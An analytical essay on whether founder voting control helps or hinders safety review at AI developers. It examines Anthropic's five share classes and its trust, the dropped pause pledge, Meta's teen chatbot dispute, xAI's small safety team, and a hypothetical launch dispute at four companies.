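Investors often replace founders. Noam Wasserman studied 212 American start-ups for *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008). By the time the companies were three years old, half of the founders were no longer chief executive, and fewer than a quarter led their companies to a public listing. By Wasserman's count, four out of five founders were forced to step down.

Wasserman's *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (2003), a study of 202 internet companies, found that founders were more likely to lose the top job after a success, either finishing the product or raising a new round of money. A growing company needs different skills from its CEO, and each round gives investors more influence. AI developers raise enormous sums to buy computing power, so a founder without extra voting rights would have good reason to worry about how investors would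 react to a delay for safety review.

Keeping control seems to cost founders money. Wasserman's *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017) examined 6,130 American start-ups and counted two levels of founder control, being chief executive and controlling the board. Each level was associated with a valuation 17.1 to 22 per cent lower. If the two reductions multiply, a company whose founder has both is worth 31 to 39 per cent less than a similar one whose founder has neither.

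A founder who accepts that loss presumably wants something besides money, which could be safety or the pleasure of being in charge. The study also cannot rule out that investors insist on control mainly at the companies they expect to be most valuable.

However, Lichtenberg cites a finding by the finance professor Jay Ritter about technology companies that go public. Over their first three years, those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Investors may accept shares with weak voting rights only from companies they badly want to own, so this is poor evidence that founder control causes the higher returns.

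Founders may also be too sure of themselves. Joon Mahn Lee, Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Hailiang Chen compared founders with hired chief executives at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares, for *Are Founder CEOs More Overconfident than Professional CEOs?* (2017). They used four measures:

- the tone of the chief executives' posts on Twitter;
- the tone of their remarks on calls with investors;
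- the accuracy of the companies' profit forecasts;
- how long the chief executives held share options that they could have cashed in.

Founders used fewer negative words in both settings. They were more likely to issue forecasts that turned out too high, and they used their options as if they thought the market undervalued their companies.

The forecasts are the strongest evidence because they can be checked against later profits. Cheerful posts may be good marketing, and a founder may hold on to options out of loyalty. None of these measures concerns safety, but a similar bias in judging safety risks would matter. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of harm at 8 per cent, and the company would gain from waiting if the chance were 5 per cent or more. A founder who habitually halves bad news would treat the risk as 4 per cent and launch. A board that saw the reviewer's estimate could correct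 a chief executive it was able to dismiss, but it would have to persuade a founder who controlled the votes.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic (2026) announced that it closed its public offering on 20 November 2026, after investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Those shares are Class A, one of five kinds described in the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

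| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to seven co-founders, the Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
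| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The number of votes attached to the Class F share rises and falls with the number of Class A votes. If *A* is the number of Class A votes, the founders' share carries

(0.501 / 0.499) × *A* = 1.004*A*

votes, so selling more stock to the public cannot dilute it.

The founders' share of Anthropic is much smaller than their share of the votes. Their holdings listed by The Financial Express add up to 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options and stock awards. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* gives Amazon's 1.92 billion shares as 14.7 per cent of the company, so the founders have roughly 13 per cent. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake. Afterwards, the founders would own less than 3 per cent of Anthropic and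 still decide most shareholder votes.

The pledge also reduces how much the founders would personally lose from a delay. At $83 a share, Dario Amodei's holding was worth about $20 billion, so a 1 per cent fall in the price would reduce its value by about $200 million. If he honoured the pledge, he would personally lose only about $40 million of that. He therefore has a weaker selfish reason to launch early, though he might still regret the $160 million lost to charity.

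Amodei cannot use the Class F share alone. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to cast it, and any four can decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no four agree, the share generally follows the Class A holders' vote. Amodei is less secure than Zuckerberg because he needs three allies. He would probably find them in most disputes, since his sister Daniela, the company's president, is one of the other six founders and all seven have worked together for years.

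### What the trust can do

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Class F and Class A holders elect the other three, who are the two Amodeis and a director who had not been named in late September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The founders' share therefore decides only a minority of board seats, though it also decides shareholder proposals and could help defeat a hostile takeover. If Amodei wanted to delay a model against investors' wishes, the trust's four directors could keep him in his job without help from Class F.

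NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can elect and remove directors but cannot dismiss Amodei, the chief executive. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, adds that under the prospectus, trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who thought a launch was dangerous would have to persuade their four directors to stop it or replace them with people who would.

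Anthropic deliberately limited its trust's power over staff. Days after OpenAI's crisis in 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap for *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, spent Thanksgiving reassuring anxious customers and investors that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a similar crisis could happen there.

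It is also uncertain whether the trustees would recognise a dangerous launch. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought they looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. (He is the blogger thezvi.)

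The board's safety and risk committee has a similar gap. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan presumably knows a lot about testing products that can kill people, which may be useful here. But neither he nor the trustees could judge a model without staff or outside experts to explain the results.

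### Who can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz wrote that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust's control of the board depends on people who work for Anthropic.

The published descriptions of the shares support part of his reading. Popular AI says the employees' Class E shares vote on "specified protections". That could mean a joint power to change the trust, but it could equally mean employees can block attempts to weaken it. Class F has no vote on the trust's four directors, so the founders could not replace them through an ordinary election.

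Delaware law makes overriding the trust difficult unless the company's charter provides for it. The board normally has to approve a charter amendment before shareholders vote on it, and a class of stock normally gets its own vote on a change that would harm its rights. The trust could therefore resist first through its directors' votes and then through the vote of its Class T share.

Anthropic has written such an exception before. When it announced the trust in 2023, it said sufficiently large majorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. A new exception that relied on founders and employees would prove Mowshowitz right. Libnanews, a Lebanese news site, reports that the final prospectus sets separate conditions for amending Class T, which is consistent with his claim but does not confirm it.

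People have disagreed about this for years. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the charter before the public offering, concluded that Class T would last until the trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not take away the trust's powers before then. The author admitted that this reading "seems crazy". Mowshowitz's reading of the new prospectus is plausible but unconfirmed.

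An override that needed employees' votes would give staff a formal role in a safety dispute. If the trust's directors blocked a launch and the founders wanted to take away the trust's powers, employees could withhold their votes. They could also side with the founders, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in 2023, and many employees would have valuable shares to protect.

### When the founders leave

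Founders can lose their place in the Founder LLC by quitting Anthropic, dying or selling too many shares, and the company can remove a founder for cause. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a transition begins. Libnanews reports that the transition lasts 450 days and that Anthropic then buys back the Class F share for nothing.

The trust keeps its share and still elects a majority of directors, while Class A holders elect the rest and decide general matters. KSL reports that the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year. Companies once used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers.

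Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. That may overstate the trust's power, because it would still have no authority over strategy. But its directors would choose the next chief executive, whose friends would no longer hold 50.1 per cent of the votes. A head of safety who objected to a launch would then appeal to directors whom the chief executive could not threaten to outvote.

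### Anthropic's founders and their pledge to pause

The argument that founder control protects safety review assumes that secure founders would use their freedom to be careful. Anthropic's founders have acted on their worries about AI before. All seven had worked at OpenAI, according to TIME, and Dario Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to developing AI safely. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) says that he and six colleagues left over disagreements about safety.

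Contrary Research cites a report that the split followed disagreements about OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Some staff feared that large companies would control the technology. The two explanations are compatible, since a powerful investor might well demand faster launches. The founders didn't have the votes to stop that, so they left. Their departure is good evidence that they cared about safety in 2020, but weaker evidence of what they would do now that they have their own company to protect.

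Anthropic has given up some business since then. It held back its Mythos model and, according to its prospectus, chose not to develop image and video generators so that it could put more computing power into its research and safety priorities. Forgoing the generators may also have made commercial sense, because it let a company short of chips concentrate on what it did best.

The strongest evidence against relying on the founders is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training or deploying a model if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause unilaterally and recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. TIME reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the AI race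 and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The new policy adds that if one careful company stops, the developers with the weakest protections will lead the field. Founder control does nothing to solve that problem, because Amodei's colleagues can protect him from pressure from shareholders but not from competition with OpenAI.

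GovAI, a research organisation, largely accepted this reasoning. It agreed that no company could solve the problem alone, noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and preferred an honest rule to a promise nobody would keep. But it warned that many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they might now take their promises less seriously too.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME that the change showed methods for assessing risk were falling behind the models. He also worried that without clear thresholds, a company could let danger rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The same concern applies to a reviewer at Anthropic, who before February could argue that inadequate safeguards required a pause but now also has to show that the company is in a position to pause.

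The founders could not change the policy on their own. The previous version required the board's approval for changes, after consultation with the trust, though the trust did not have to agree. Outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees objected.

None of this shows how the Class F share affects safety review. The Information reported in August that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power, and the company both dropped its pledge in February and delayed its next model before the share existed. Those decisions are evidence of what the founders want, which matters more when they control the company.

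The prospectus suggests that Anthropic's founders still feel pressure to move quickly. By Mowshowitz's account, the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to improve AI, and it played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Statements to investors have to satisfy securities lawyers, so they may understate what the founders would give up. Even so, a reviewer who asks for four weeks would be right to wonder whether Anthropic told the truth to investors or to its other audiences.

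### Zuckerberg and chatbots for teenagers

Meta is a clearer test of the opposite argument, because Zuckerberg already had control when staff objected. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in a lawsuit over children's safety. In them, staff worried in early 2024 that Meta was building chatbots for companionship, including romantic and sexual conversations, and that minors would use them.

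One employee wrote in a March 2024 message that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could switch the chatbots off. The managers in charge of Meta's generative AI refused, saying it was Zuckerberg's decision. The attorney general accused Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", of rejecting its safety staff's recommendations.

The filings contain no messages that Zuckerberg wrote. They show what employees understood him to want, and managers sometimes attribute their own decisions to the chief executive. Some messages say he wanted to block explicit conversations for younger teenagers and stop adults from having romantic conversations with chatbots that posed as minors. But according to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, he wanted less restrictive rules than staff had proposed.

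Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the attorney general had cherry-picked documents to create an inaccurate picture. He pointed to Zuckerberg's instructions on explicit chatbots as evidence that the chief executive had set limits. Days before the filings became public, Meta had suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version with parental controls. Almost two years after the message about parental controls, the company had adopted something close to what staff had wanted.

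In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta rulebook that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Zuckerberg had failed to stop this, and Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta said the passages were mistaken and removed them. A founder is unlikely to hear an objection if the people responsible for raising it have approved the document.

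OpenAI's plan to allow erotica for adults also met internal opposition, although no founder controls the votes there. Founder control is therefore a poor explanation for why companies want such products. It better explains why staff at Meta had nowhere higher to take the matter after managers cited Zuckerberg's decision. The directors who could overrule him need his votes to keep their seats.

Shareholders had tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings. Some investors therefore wanted more caution than the founder did, whereas the argument that founder control protects safety review assumes the reverse. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, The Straits Times reports. Investors could not remove Zuckerberg, but he owns roughly an eighth of the company, so his share of the cost could exceed $2 billion.

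### The safety team at xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 after warning about the dangers of AI for years. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026. xAI should have been a good place for safety reviewers to work if a secure founder who said he feared AI were enough to protect them.

Former employees gave a different account. In January 2026 CNN reported that Musk had long been unhappy about restrictions on Grok, xAI's chatbot, and had complained at a meeting about limits on its image generator. Three members of the company's small safety team had recently announced that they were leaving. The Washington Post reported the following month that the team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

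By then, users had used Grok to make many sexualised pictures of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. One former employee told The Verge that "safety is a dead org at xAI". Another said Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he associated safety with censorship.

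When critics objected that xAI lacked a safety team, Musk replied that safety was everyone's job and that he did not want a powerless department meant to reassure outsiders. He has a point, since a department that can only advise may give executives an excuse to stop worrying. But someone still has to test the image generator before it launches, and two or three people could not have tested much. Musk also said that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok and that the company would fix any failure at once. In mid-January, xAI stopped Grok on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

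The former employees were anonymous, and the three who left had not publicly given a disagreement with Musk as their reason. No one has published a memo showing that safety staff asked him to delay the image generator and he refused. The reports do support the simpler claim that xAI had few people able to raise a detailed objection and a founder known to dislike restrictions. In that situation a reviewer might keep quiet, leaving Musk with no objection to override.

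A fair comparison should include OpenAI and Google as well as the companies run by Anthropic's founders, Zuckerberg and Musk. Three of the four overrides described earlier happened at OpenAI, where no founder controls the shareholder vote. The fourth was at Google, whose founders still have just over half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, but let Sundar Pichai run it. Investors and a non-profit had more influence over the chief executive at OpenAI, but that did not make its reviewers any safer.

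### The same launch at four companies

Suppose a reviewer at each of four companies finishes her tests on Friday and asks for four more weeks. The chief executive listens but still wants to launch on Monday. The table shows who at each company could stop him and what would protect the decision to stop him.

| Company | Who could stop the launch | Who could remove them | Who could remove the chief executive |
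|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A majority of the directors | The trust, for four of them; founders' votes, for the other three | The directors |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee, or the directors | The non-profit's board | The company's directors, whom the non-profit's board appoints |
| Meta | The directors, on paper | Zuckerberg, with his votes | The directors, on paper |
| SpaceX, for xAI | The directors, on paper | Musk, probably, with his votes | The directors, on paper |

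At Anthropic, the two Amodeis sit on the board. If both wanted to launch, stopping them would take four of the other five directors. Suppose each of the five would independently back the delay with a probability of 80 per cent. The chance that at least four would do so is

5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 74 per cent.

If the seventh director sided with the Amodeis, the trust's four directors would all have to agree, and the chance would drop to 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. The founders' votes normally decide who fills the seventh seat. The trust could replace a reluctant director of its own, but it would probably struggle to do so over a weekend.

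OpenAI has the most direct route to stopping the release, because its committee can halt it without dismissing Altman or winning a vote of the company's directors. The reviewer would have to get her results to the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, by Sunday. If Altman ignored the committee, the directors could remove him, but they would face the same difficulties as in 2023.

At Meta, the directors could order Zuckerberg to wait, and he could then replace them. They might still order a delay if they feared that shareholders would sue them for ignoring her memo. A director who resigned in protest would also embarrass him, but the model would still launch.

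Musk holds a similar position at SpaceX, whose public offering concentrated power in him, according to The Straits Times. SpaceX's directors also oversee rockets and satellites, so they might not hear about a dispute over Grok until after Monday. The reviewer's best hope would be Musk himself, or a researcher he would struggle to replace. If neither helped, she could take her results to California's attorney general, provided the danger was serious enough for the law to protect her.
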